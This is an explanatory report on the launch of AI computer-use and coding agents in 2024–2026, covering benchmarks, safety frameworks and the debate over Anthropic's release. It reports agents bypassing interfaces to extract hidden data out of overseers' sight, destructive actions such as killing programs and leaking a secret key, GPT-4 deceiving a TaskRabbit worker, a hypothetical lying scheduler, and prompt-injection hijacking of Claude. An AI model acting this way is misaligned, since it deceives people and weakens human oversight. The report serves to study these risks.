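# How frontier AI developers launched computer-use and coding agents, and the safety reasons they gave (2024–2025)

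## How AI agents operate a computer and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking a series of actions with software, whereas a chatbot only answers in text. Between October 2024 and December 2025, several large developers, including Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google, released such agents. Some operate a whole computer through its screen, some work only on websites, and some write and run code. Each agent is built on a large language model, a program that its developer trains on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, then trains further to follow instructions. Recent models also accept images, so they can work from a screenshot.

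### The loop

A user starts an agent by giving it a goal in ordinary language. Software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the goal. The model responds with an action, such as a click or a line of typing. The software carries out the action and takes a new screenshot, and another round begins, until the model reports that the task is finished or that user input is needed. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the announcement of the model behind the browser agent Operator, divides each round into perception, reasoning and action. In the reasoning stage, the model writes out what the screenshots so far show and which step should follow. A coding agent runs the same loop on files and program output.

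The model does not control the computer directly. When Anthropic launched computer use in October 2024, the programmer Willison (2024) noted in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* that customers had to supply their own computer, send Claude screenshots from it, and carry out the commands Claude returned. To click a button, the model has to specify a point on the screen, which earlier models could not do reliably. According to Anthropic's launch post, *Developing a computer use model*, Claude learned to count the pixels between the cursor and its target.

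*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions under incomplete information. It has a set of states S (everything true of the computer at a given moment), a set of observations O and a set of actions A. At step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ, containing the instruction and a screenshot or text description of the screen, and issues an action aₜ. A transition function T: S × A → S gives the new state sₜ₊₁, and the agent receives a new observation oₜ₊₁. The loop stops when the agent declares the task done or impossible, or reaches a step limit, which was 15 in the paper's experiments. A reward function R then scores the result between 0 and 1.

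A computer is only partially observable to an agent that relies on screenshots. A screenshot leaves out whatever is behind a window, and the screen can change as soon as the software takes it. Anthropic compared Claude's view to a flipbook, which misses a notification that appears and disappears between two pictures. In one booking task in XLANG Lab and collaborators' *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a promotional pop-up drifts across the page. The agent correctly locates the close button, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

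Ordering groceries, one of the uses OpenAI proposed for Operator, might go as follows. The first screenshot shows an empty browser, and the agent types in the shop's address. The next shows the home page, so the agent clicks on the search box and types "whole milk". Several products appear, and the agent compares them with the user's list and clicks to add one. The next screenshot may show one item in the basket, or it may show that a cookie notice blocked the click, in which case the agent closes the notice and tries again. After dozens of these rounds, the basket matches the list and the agent reaches the checkout. Because the next click would spend the user's money, the agent should stop here for a confirmation, a pause in which the user approves an action before the agent takes it.

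A mistake early in this chain carries through the rest. If the agent reads "six bananas" as six bunches, the order will be wrong even if every later step is correct. Reliability also varied considerably with the task. In OpenAI's trials, the model entered a seven-item grocery list into a to-do app in all ten attempts but completed a detailed house search in only three out of ten.

### Where the agent acts

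The damage an error can do depends on what the agent can reach. An agent with full *computer use* can reach every program on the machine, every file the account can open, and every service the user has signed in to. Within hours of the launch, Willison had Claude installing missing software and compiling programs, inside a container that isolated it from the rest of his laptop. The typical error that nobody can undo is lost work. While Anthropic's staff were filming demonstrations, Claude clicked on the wrong thing and stopped a long screen recording, and all the footage was lost. In *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent repeatedly killed an office program and ignored its warnings about document recovery. Another noticed that the disk had about 398 MB free, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, and filled the disk. Researchers run these tests on virtual machines that they can reset to a saved state, but ordinary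 users can seldom do that with their own computers.

A *browser agent* acts only on websites, either in a browser that the developer hosts or in the user's own. It has less access to files, but in a signed-in browser it can use the user's email, shopping, calendar and bank accounts, where its mistakes can affect other people. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company's published report on Operator's safety tests and safeguards, lists mistakes from a pre-release trial that were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient, a medication reminder set for the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. The user's own browser is riskier than a hosted one because it is usually already signed in to many accounts.

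*Coding agents* read, edit and run code in a user's project or in a copy of it. Mistaken edits are the easiest errors to reverse, because programmers normally keep earlier versions of every file. The commands that agents run can do things that are harder to undo, such as deleting files outside the project, changing a live database or sending data elsewhere. One agent in *OSWorld 2.0* uploaded a project to the code-hosting service GitLab, as the task required, but published a secret access key with it. Deleting the file afterwards does not help if someone has already copied the key, so the owner has to cancel it.

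These categories describe products more than abilities. In that test, GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model, had a desktop and a mouse but still spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and direct file operations. Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about evenly between those methods and the visible screen.

### How well agents perform

Developers have mostly measured progress with OSWorld, a test that Xie and colleagues published in April 2024. It has 369 everyday tasks on a Linux desktop with a browser, a mail program, a spreadsheet and other common software. A script checks the state of the machine after each task. People completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best model at the time completed 12.24%. Claude reached 14.9% in October 2024, and OpenAI's model reached 38.1% in January 2025.

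OSWorld scores after July 2025 come from a repaired version of the test. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that XLANG Lab, the group behind the test, fixed about 300 faults. Websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors, some instructions were ambiguous, and some scripts rejected correct answers. The group mostly changed the scoring rather than the tasks, to preserve continuity, and did not measure human performance again. So when OpenAI announced in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 had surpassed people, with 75.0% against 72.4%, the human figure came from the unrepaired 2024 test. Small differences in scores also call for caution because a model's settings can affect them. The same announcement reports that an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rose from 64.7% to 74.0% with a setting that let it see screenshots at their original resolution.

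| Date | System | Version of the test | Tasks completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model tested | OSWorld | 12.24% | Xie and colleagues |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OSWorld | 14.9% | Anthropic |
| January 2025 | Computer-Using Agent | OSWorld | 38.1% | OpenAI |
| July 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | OSWorld-Verified | 43.9% | XLANG Lab |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | OSWorld-Verified | 75.0% | OpenAI |
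| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld-Verified | 83.5% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% | *OSWorld 2.0* |

The score drops in the last row because the test changed to OSWorld 2.0. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, treats it as a separate, harder benchmark. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes for the original tasks, and an agent completes a task only if it passes all of roughly 27 checkpoints. With partial credit, Opus 4.8 scored 54.8%. The agents could click and write code well enough, but they lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it.

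Newer models have since done better. In July 2026, Anthropic claimed in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that the model outperformed every other model at any given cost. In September, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's scores can't simply be added to the table, because they are comparable with Opus 4.8's 20.6% only if OpenAI also counted only full completions. Opus 4.8 scored 34 points higher with partial credit.

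### Three sources of harm

OpenAI sorted the dangers of Operator by who or what is "misaligned", meaning at odds with what the agent should be doing. A misaligned user might ask for something harmful, such as buying illegal drugs or committing fraud under someone else's name. A chatbot that complies with such a request supplies information, but an agent could place the order.

The model might be at fault even when the user's request is innocent. OpenAI's examples range from a typo in an email to a large payment to the wrong party. Other faults are less like accidents. *OSWorld 2.0* examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%, mainly when they met an obstacle. Reading a page's underlying data may be harmless and is often faster, but it happens out of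 sight, which weakens any safeguard that relies on a person watching the screen.

Finally, the *website* might be hostile and try to make the agent act against its user. OpenAI also classed this danger as a kind of model mistake, which makes sense because the page can do harm only if the model follows its instructions. Asking the user to confirm a payment therefore helps against an attacker as well as against the model misreading a shopping list.

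### Prompt injection

Hostile websites manipulate agents mainly through prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a page, an email or a file and the agent obeys it as if it came from the user. The standard measure of the danger is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants.

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of every page as one continuous input, and it computes its next output from all of it. Conventional software keeps instructions separate from data, so a mail program can display a message containing the words "delete everything" without deleting anything. Developers label the parts of a model's input and train the model to give the user's words priority over a stranger's. This training produces a strong tendency, but the model's design doesn't prevent a sentence on a web page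 from working as a command. Willison reported that at launch Anthropic warned customers that Claude would sometimes follow commands it found in content, even against the user's instructions, and advised them to keep it away from sensitive data and actions.

An agent needs to follow some of the instructions it finds in pages and messages to do useful work, so a rule to ignore them all would not solve the problem. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a written guide, and change course when a new email arrives. In another, a colleague's chat message overrides an earlier purchasing rule, and the agent fails if it ignores the message. An attacker's message can look much the same. The agent has to judge whose text carries authority, using the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead. In January 2025, OpenAI described resistance to such attacks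 as an open research problem and said it expected attackers to devise new attacks.

### Two frameworks for catastrophic risk

Anthropic and OpenAI also assess their agents under written frameworks for much more serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons. A low risk rating under either framework does not show how often an agent buys the wrong item or follows malicious instructions on a web page.

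Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) requires stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. It groups these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. Before launching computer use, Anthropic checked whether the new skill raised the risks the policy covers. It concluded that Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained at ASL-2 and needed no safeguards beyond those already in place. Anthropic reserved the higher levels for future models that present catastrophic risks.

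OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to rate dangerous capabilities and set the safeguards that each rating requires. In January 2025, the framework covered persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to copy itself elsewhere, improve itself or acquire resources. OpenAI rated each category Low, Medium, High or Critical, and it rated Operator Medium for persuasion and Low for the other three. A revision in April 2025 kept only the High and Critical ratings.

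## What developers had said and held back before October 2024

Critics of the agent launches later accused the developers of giving up their earlier caution. Before October 2024, developers had delayed some releases, declined to publish work that would speed up AI progress, and limited what a model could do without a person. Their statements differed in how binding they were. A few were self-imposed commitments to act in a certain way under stated conditions, others announced an intention, and several were recommendations to the whole industry.

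### Delayed releases

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose, although a good result usually took a few tries. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would withhold the full model, the dataset and the training code, and publish only a version with 117 million parameters. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages.

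OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, so withholding it would not stop the technology from spreading. The company hoped to limit how many organisations reproduced it at first, and to give researchers time to discuss when to publish such work. It promised only to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

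In May 2019, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing a family of models gradually so that people could study the effects of each step. It released a 345-million-parameter version to the public and shared the two larger versions with partners in AI and security research. OpenAI judged that the 345-million version carried more risk of misuse than the first version but substantially less than the full model. It also believed that many others could already train a similar model, which reduced the benefit of holding it back.

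OpenAI's follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), described the intervals between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits. MIT Technology Review noted that OpenAI considered both the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI had found no malicious uses of the published versions and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, some of which also chose a staged release. OpenAI planned to publish the full model within months unless the smaller versions caused harm.

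The lack of observed misuse may mean that the precautions prevented harm or that OpenAI overestimated the danger. There is no way to tell which without a comparable model that was released without delay. The replications are clearer evidence that one company could delay access to the technology only briefly. Critics later disputed OpenAI's account of this episode, but the company's 2019 documents describe the delay as temporary and experimental.

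Several people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic. The company trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and prioritized using it for safety research over releasing it to the public. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explained this choice in March 2023, by which time Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between it and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. A commenter on the forum thread *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* tentatively took this to mean that Claude was still slightly ahead of those systems.

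Anthropic's 2022 delay applied to one model, and its account of the delay contained no rule for later ones. For both companies, the case for waiting weakened as other developers caught up, and neither had promised to hold back a model once others had matched it.

The GPT-2 case also differs from the later agent launches because it concerned publishing the model's parameters. Once a company publishes parameters, anyone can copy them and the company cannot take them back. A company that runs a model on its own servers can still change its safeguards or withdraw it, although it cannot undo what the model has already done for a user. A company could therefore withhold GPT-2's parameters and later offer an agent as a service without contradicting itself.

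### Anthropic and the pace of AI progress

*Core views on AI safety* is the main source for the belief that Anthropic had promised not to advance AI capabilities. In it, Anthropic wrote that it usually did not publish research that makes models better at tasks in general, "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It added that it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities (the most advanced in the field), even when it published nothing about how they worked.

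The passage describes a practice and an aim. The word "generally" allows exceptions, and "thoughtful" gives no test for which demonstrations to avoid. Anthropic did not promise to stop research that improved its models. It listed this research as one of its three main kinds of work because its safety researchers studied the resulting models.

Anthropic justified building such models by arguing that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers who worked only on small systems might miss them. It said that some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques and revises its own answers under written principles. It also said that researchers need to see how a model's behaviour changes as it grows, because they are concerned with future models. If a future model turned out to be very dangerous,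 Anthropic expected that only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

The company acknowledged that this created a difficult trade-off. It wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from accelerating "the deployment of dangerous technologies". It also argued that excessive caution could leave the most safety-conscious researchers far behind the frontier and slow vital work. The document does not specify how much acceleration a given amount of safety research would justify.

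Anthropic had presented deployment as part of its purpose from the start. Matuschak's notes, *Anthropic AI*, quote the company's May 2021 announcement of its goal to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them for people's benefit. A forum commenter later recalled an Anthropic employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front of the field but not lead it, to avoid intensifying a race. This is weak evidence of company policy because the remark is second-hand and the employee is unnamed. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* contains no such commitment.

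Anthropic planned to commit "in the near future" to developing models above a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards, and to letting an outside organisation evaluate its models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy later put such thresholds into practice, but they do not require a developer to wait for its competitors before releasing a new ability.

Anthropic also left open in the document whether future systems would act independently or merely generate information for people. It said it was "very concerned" about the effects of rapid deployment on society, but it set no limit on what Claude could do with software. A reader could fairly have expected Anthropic to be reluctant to lead the field in public demonstrations, but the document contained no promise that it would never do so.

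### Limits on web access and tools

By December 2021, OpenAI had considered the danger of letting a model act on the web. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) describes versions of GPT-3 trained to answer questions using a text-only browser. The model could search with Bing, follow links, find text on a page, scroll, go back, quote a passage and stop browsing. The software ignored any other command. In 56% of comparisons, human judges preferred the best version's answers to those of people using the same browser, so a model could be useful without being able to change anything online.

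Nakano and colleagues used Wikipedia to explain why these limits mattered. A model able to fill in forms could edit an article and then cite it as a reliable-looking source for its own answer. If the model did this by chance during training and the answer received a higher score, reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, would probably strengthen the habit. WebGPT used the live web during training as well, so the danger could arise before any public release.

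OpenAI's researchers judged the risk from WebGPT itself to be very low, because the model could only send searches and follow existing links. A sufficiently capable system might get around such limits, but WebGPT seemed far from able to. They argued that developers of more capable models should face a heavier burden of proof that web access was safe, "even at train time", and suggested tripwire tests to help catch a model exploiting its access early on.

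This was only a recommendation, and Nakano and colleagues did not specify what evidence would meet the burden of proof or who would judge it. Their discussion of live web access covered what the model might do by itself, but not prompt injection from hostile pages. They also noted that citations made WebGPT's answers look more authoritative, which could weaken human oversight by leading users to rely on them too much.

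OpenAI built similar limits into a product in March 2023, when it announced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) describes two that OpenAI hosted itself. The browser could retrieve pages but could not submit forms, a limit that OpenAI believed would reduce but not eliminate some safety risks. The code interpreter ran programs in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access. OpenAI first opened plugins to a small group of developers and paying ChatGPT users.

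Before launching plugins, OpenAI asked its staff and outside testers to attack the system. They found that plugins released without safeguards could carry out sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent emails and spam, bypass safety restrictions, or misuse information they received. OpenAI used these findings to design safeguards and justify gradual access. It therefore knew about prompt injection in tool-using models 19 months before Anthropic launched computer use.

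ChatGPT could still take actions through plugins, despite the limits on OpenAI's browser. Twelve companies, including the grocery service Instacart and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable, created the first outside plugins, and OpenAI mentioned booking flights and ordering food among the possible uses. OpenAI was cautious mainly about the open-ended access a browser could provide. A plugin exposes a fixed set of functions that a company has chosen to offer, while a browser that can submit forms can potentially act on any website, including sites whose owners never prepared for an AI user.

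These restrictions were real, but OpenAI did not commit to keeping them. It called the code interpreter's lack of internet access "the right initial tradeoff" and planned to make plugins more widely available as it learned more.

### Recommendations for agents

By December 2023, OpenAI staff were writing about agents as a class of product. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues called a system more "agentic" the better it could adapt to achieve complex goals in complex environments with little direct supervision. They divided responsibility among the model's developer, the company deploying it in a product, and the user. In their example, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval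 for purchases, and the user could have chosen not to let the agent spend money. Each might blame the others unless they had agreed in advance on what each should do.

The paper proposed seven practices, each with unresolved difficulties.

| Practice | What it involves | A difficulty the authors raised |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate suitability for the task | Test the agent in conditions close to real use, especially its high-risk actions | Rare errors add up over a long task |
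| Constrain actions and require approval | Ask the user before high-stakes actions and block some actions entirely | Users may approve requests without considering them |
| Set default behaviours | Prefer the least disruptive action and ask when the goal is unclear | Too many questions make the agent harder to use |
| Make activity legible | Show the user the agent's reasoning and a record of its actions | The written reasoning may not match how the model decided |
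| Monitor automatically | Use a second AI system to review the agent's reasoning and actions | An attack on the agent may also mislead the monitor |
| Make agents attributable | Give an agent an identifier linked to an accountable person | Bad actors have strong reasons to forge identifiers |
| Keep agents interruptible | Let the user stop the agent at any time, with a fallback for unfinished work | Stopping midway may leave a task half done |

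Agents are difficult to evaluate because small error rates compound over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A test of single steps would make this agent look almost perfect. Shavit and colleagues saw few better options than testing the whole agent in realistic conditions, and they noted that similar problems had significantly slowed the deployment of self-driving cars. They suggested that deployers and users might have to rely more on measures such as human approval until evaluation improved.

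Blocking an action may also fail, because an agent that cannot take a forbidden step might email a person and persuade them to take it. The paper recommended strict network controls and sandboxes, but expressed doubt that existing sandboxes could contain highly capable agents.

They called their list "initial" and said the practices were insufficient even for the systems of the day. The list did not cover ways to stop attackers from hijacking an agent, which they expected to be a significant challenge requiring new practices. One form of hijacking, prompt injection, became a central safety problem for the agents that followed.

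The paper also warned about competition. A software company that believes a rival is using unsupervised coding agents to add features faster may feel forced to do the same, even though the agents sometimes introduce serious security flaws. Every company could then end up with vulnerable software, even if each would have preferred to move more slowly. Competition on price might also lead deployers to cut back on monitoring, since using a second model to check everything the first one writes could double the running cost.

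Shavit and colleagues addressed these recommendations to the whole industry, including OpenAI. They hoped the practices would be "building blocks" for agreed standards, but had no strong recommendations yet on how to structure accountability. They did not commit OpenAI to adopting all seven practices before it launched an agent, and they did not propose that companies wait until researchers had answered the open questions.

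Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, raised similar concerns in a broader report written with several partner institutions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) argued that the more autonomously an assistant acts for its user, the greater the potential for harmful misuse and for accidents from badly specified or misunderstood instructions.

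One of their examples is a scheduling assistant trained when its user liked to meet in restaurants. A pandemic begins, and the user no longer wants to. The assistant has learned to pursue restaurant meetings as a goal in themselves, so it lies about a vaccine's effectiveness to persuade the user to attend one. It is still competent but pursues the wrong goal. Its training data contained no errors to correct, but did not show which of two goals the user had in mind.

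The scheduler is hypothetical, but Gabriel and colleagues also described a real test of OpenAI's GPT-4. Testers prompted the model to ask a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated visitors. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped. The test shows that a model could deceive someone during a task, but not how often one would do so without such prompting.

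The report recommended attack testing before release, monitoring after it, and responsible disclosure of weaknesses. It also called for tests of how assistants affect users, other agents and society, because existing tests mostly examined the model alone. It addressed developers, policymakers, academic researchers and the public, and its recommendations did not bind Google's product teams. The report acknowledged that some risks would become clear only as developers built and deployed assistants.

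### Iterative deployment

OpenAI had already turned a similar idea into a policy called iterative deployment, under which it releases systems in steps and learns from their use. When it announced plugins in March 2023, it wrote that it was acting "in line with our iterative deployment philosophy" and wanted to study the plugins' real-world use, effects and safety problems. The wording shows that OpenAI already considered the approach established more than a year and a half before the first agent launch.

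The approach resembles the staged release of GPT-2, since both proceed in small steps with a review of what each one reveals. OpenAI published successively larger GPT-2 models, and selected partners studied the most capable version before its public release. With plugins, it gave the same product to more and more people, and public use became part of the research. This kind of policy can justify starting with a small group, but it also gives the developer a reason to release, because it cannot learn from use until people are using the system. In the plugins announcement, OpenAI set no specific test that the product had to pass before it expanded access.

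In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) credited the company's "practical experience with iterative deployment" with improvements to its safety work. Reuters reported in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) that, under the new framework, OpenAI would deploy its latest technology only if the company judged it safe in specific areas, such as cybersecurity and nuclear threats, and that its board could reverse safety decisions.

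This was the firmest restriction OpenAI placed on its own releases in this period, but it applied only to catastrophic risks. OpenAI called the framework "a living document", and it could rewrite the rule, as it later did.

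## Anthropic's release of computer use in October 2024 and its case for going early

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) described it as the first frontier model to offer computer use in public beta. Developers could use the feature through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon and Google. Six companies had already begun trying it on tasks that took dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps. One of them, Replit, was using it to develop a feature that checks apps while the company's coding agent builds them.

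Developers supplied the machine that Claude controlled, so they decided which files, accounts and websites it could reach. To help them start, Anthropic published demonstration code that set up a Linux desktop inside a container. Willison got it running with a single command.

### What Claude could do at launch

Anthropic called computer use experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone". Claude had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming, so the company encouraged developers to start with low-risk tasks. Anthropic presented two other errors as amusing. Claude once accidentally stopped the recording of a demonstration, and another time it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

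Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the report on the new models' tests and safeguards, breaks down Claude's 14.9% score on OSWorld by type of task. Claude completed 22% of the tasks when Anthropic raised the limit from 15 steps to 50 and tuned the prompt. Because Anthropic made both changes together, the figures do not show how much each one helped. Success rose from 7.7% to 17.9% on office tasks and from 24.5% to 40.8% on tasks in professional software. On tasks that ran across several applications, it rose only from 7.9% to 10.9%, compared with about 73% for people. Success on operating-system tasks fell from 54.2% to 41.7%, but the margins of error were wide enough that the drop may be due to chance.

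These scores matter to the case for release because a model that fails nearly four in five tasks is also of limited use for fraud. Anthropic relied on this weakness when it discussed the risk to the US presidential election, then two weeks away. It judged that computer use was not yet capable enough, or able to run at a large enough scale, to add much to the risks that existing models already posed.

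### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic set out its reasons for going early in the launch post on how it had developed the ability. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Computer use mainly makes it easier for a model to apply the skills it already has. It does not fundamentally increase those skills.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with computer use included, still needs only ASL-2 safeguards.
3. Future models may present catastrophic risks and need ASL-3 or ASL-4 safeguards, and computer use might make those risks worse.
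4. If Anthropic introduces computer use now, it can begin work on the safety problems "before the stakes are too high".
5. It is therefore likely better to introduce computer use now than to add it for the first time to a much more dangerous model.

Anthropic itself used the word "likely". The argument also assumes that models will eventually gain the ability to use computers, because otherwise a developer could avoid the later danger by never adding it. Anthropic's experience training Claude makes this plausible. The first breakthrough took much trial and error, but after practicing on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, Claude applied the skill to other software faster than the researchers expected. A more capable model could presumably learn it at least as easily.

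To support the second premise, Anthropic considered each risk area in its Responsible Scaling Policy. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it reasoned that being able to click and type adds little extreme risk unless the model also has the relevant knowledge and skills, which separate tests measure. On cybersecurity, it accepted that computer use might let novices run attack scripts through a visual interface, but thought that people who needed this much help probably lacked the other knowledge required to pose an extreme threat. On autonomy, Anthropic was already testing for software-engineering skill as an early sign of danger. It kept the existing tests because it did not think a model needed to operate a screen to become good at software engineering.

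Anthropic called this reasoning preliminary and promised more research as computer use improved. The cybersecurity part of the argument is the most vulnerable to change, because it depends on who the users are and how much of the work they must still do themselves. A stronger model could supply the knowledge that novices lack.

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, two government testing bodies, jointly tested the upgraded model before release, and METR, an independent evaluation group, assessed it separately. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, the outside testers reported results but did not say whether the model was safe or fit for release. Their involvement is evidence that others looked for dangerous capabilities, but not that they endorsed Anthropic's decision.

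An ASL-2 rating also covers only part of the safety question. Anthropic wrote that its main concern with computer use was present-day harm, naming spam, misinformation and fraud. For these harms the first premise is little reassurance, because a fraudster may not need a new skill, only an easier way to use an existing one. Anthropic's red team, staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses, found that computer use could be used to create accounts and distribute content in bulk, get around age checks and fill in forms abusively. The company considered none of these risks imminent.

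Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, later argued that Anthropic's safety policy had focused from its first version on possible future catastrophes at the expense of harm from current technology (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). Applied to computer use, her criticism is partly wrong, since Anthropic did put present harms first in its launch post. But the only formal standard it said the release had met was for catastrophic risk, and it published no comparable threshold for fraud or hijacked agents.

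The addendum also reports that the upgraded Sonnet correctly refused 89.2% of a set of harmful requests drawn from real conversations, down from 96.4% for its predecessor. It also refused fewer harmless requests, 5.3% against 11.0%. Anthropic's red team tested the model in six languages and fourteen policy areas and found slightly lower overall harm rates than the predecessor's, so the fall in refusals does not prove that the new model was more dangerous. These were tests of conversation, however, and the addendum has no equivalent figures for requests that Claude carried out on a computer.

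### Safeguards and who had to apply them

Anthropic applied some of the safeguards itself and advised developers to apply the rest.

| Safeguard | Who applied it | Effect intended |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access during training | Anthropic | Keep the model away from live websites while it learned |
| Training against prompt injection | Anthropic | Help Claude recognise and resist hostile instructions |
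| Misuse classifiers | Anthropic | Detect computer use and judge whether harm is occurring |
| Election monitoring | Anthropic | Notice requests for election-related activity |
| Steering Claude away from some actions | Anthropic | Discourage posting on social media, registering web domains and using government sites |
| A dedicated virtual machine | Developer | Separate Claude from the developer's own files and programs |
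| Limited access to sensitive data | Developer | Leave less for an attacker to steal |
| Internet access only to necessary sites | Developer | Reduce contact with hostile pages |
| A human in the loop for sensitive tasks | Developer | Let a person stop a wrong action |

A classifier here is a separate program that sorts activity into categories, such as harmful and harmless. Anthropic could run one across all its customers because every screenshot passed through its service, but it had no such control over the customer's machine. In the terms Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI had proposed a year earlier, the model's developer took charge of detecting misuse and left the company deploying the agent to set most limits on its environment.

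Those limits were recommendations. The AI Agent Index lists no customer or usage restrictions and marks controls and guardrails as "Unknown", although Anthropic had announced its classifiers. Accounts differ on how firm Anthropic's own limits were. *Claude Controls Computers*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, says Anthropic restricted Claude from creating accounts and posting online, and might later lift the restriction. Anthropic wrote only of "nudging" Claude away from posting.

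Keeping Claude offline during training addressed a concern that OpenAI's WebGPT researchers had raised in 2021, but the precaution ended with training. Sherwood News' *Anthropic's new Claude AI can control your computer* noted on launch day that the beta version could go online, so a model that had practised on a calculator could now open any web page.

Protection against hostile web pages was the weakest part of the launch. Anthropic had built its own collection of prompt injection attacks and trained both new models on adversarial exchanges. But its addendum defined prompt injection as a malicious user feeding instructions to the model, and reported that the models had become better at recognising such prompts and keeping to the developer's instructions. Anthropic's launch post described the danger from hostile content on the screen, but the addendum does not make clear whether the training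 covered it. The addendum also gives no attack success rate, so a developer deciding how much access to allow could not tell how often Claude would follow instructions on a hostile page.

Willison soon reported, in an update to his launch-day notes, that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had hijacked Claude's computer use through a web page, and remarked on how easy it had been. The attack confirmed a weakness that Anthropic had already warned developers about in its documentation. It also showed how much depended on developers following Anthropic's advice, because a hijacked agent can do far less damage in an empty virtual machine than with access to its owner's email.

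### Criticism from OpenAI and others

Some of the sharpest criticism came from Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, who accused Anthropic of releasing an agent without proper safeguards. According to a January 2025 update to The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024), he said OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" for doing the same. TechBriefly's *OpenAI plans January launch for autonomous AI tool Operator* (2025) reports that he predicted "negative reactions" in a post on X. The two versions agree in substance, but at least one must be a paraphrase.

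Zaremba was complaining about reputation as well as safety. Even if the public did judge OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic, that would not show that Anthropic's release was unsafe.

Landymore's *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"* relays a report by the technology publication The Information that some other OpenAI employees were taken aback by Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude. They objected that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk of prompt injection but then mainly told developers to isolate Claude from sensitive data. The employees are unnamed and the account is second-hand, but they described the advice accurately.

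The critics worked for OpenAI, a direct competitor that was preparing its own agent, Operator. OpenAI had reportedly delayed Operator over concerns about prompt injection, so its staff had an interest in presenting the delay as responsible and Anthropic's speed as careless. Anthropic does not seem to have answered either criticism in public, so its defence is what it wrote in its launch documents.

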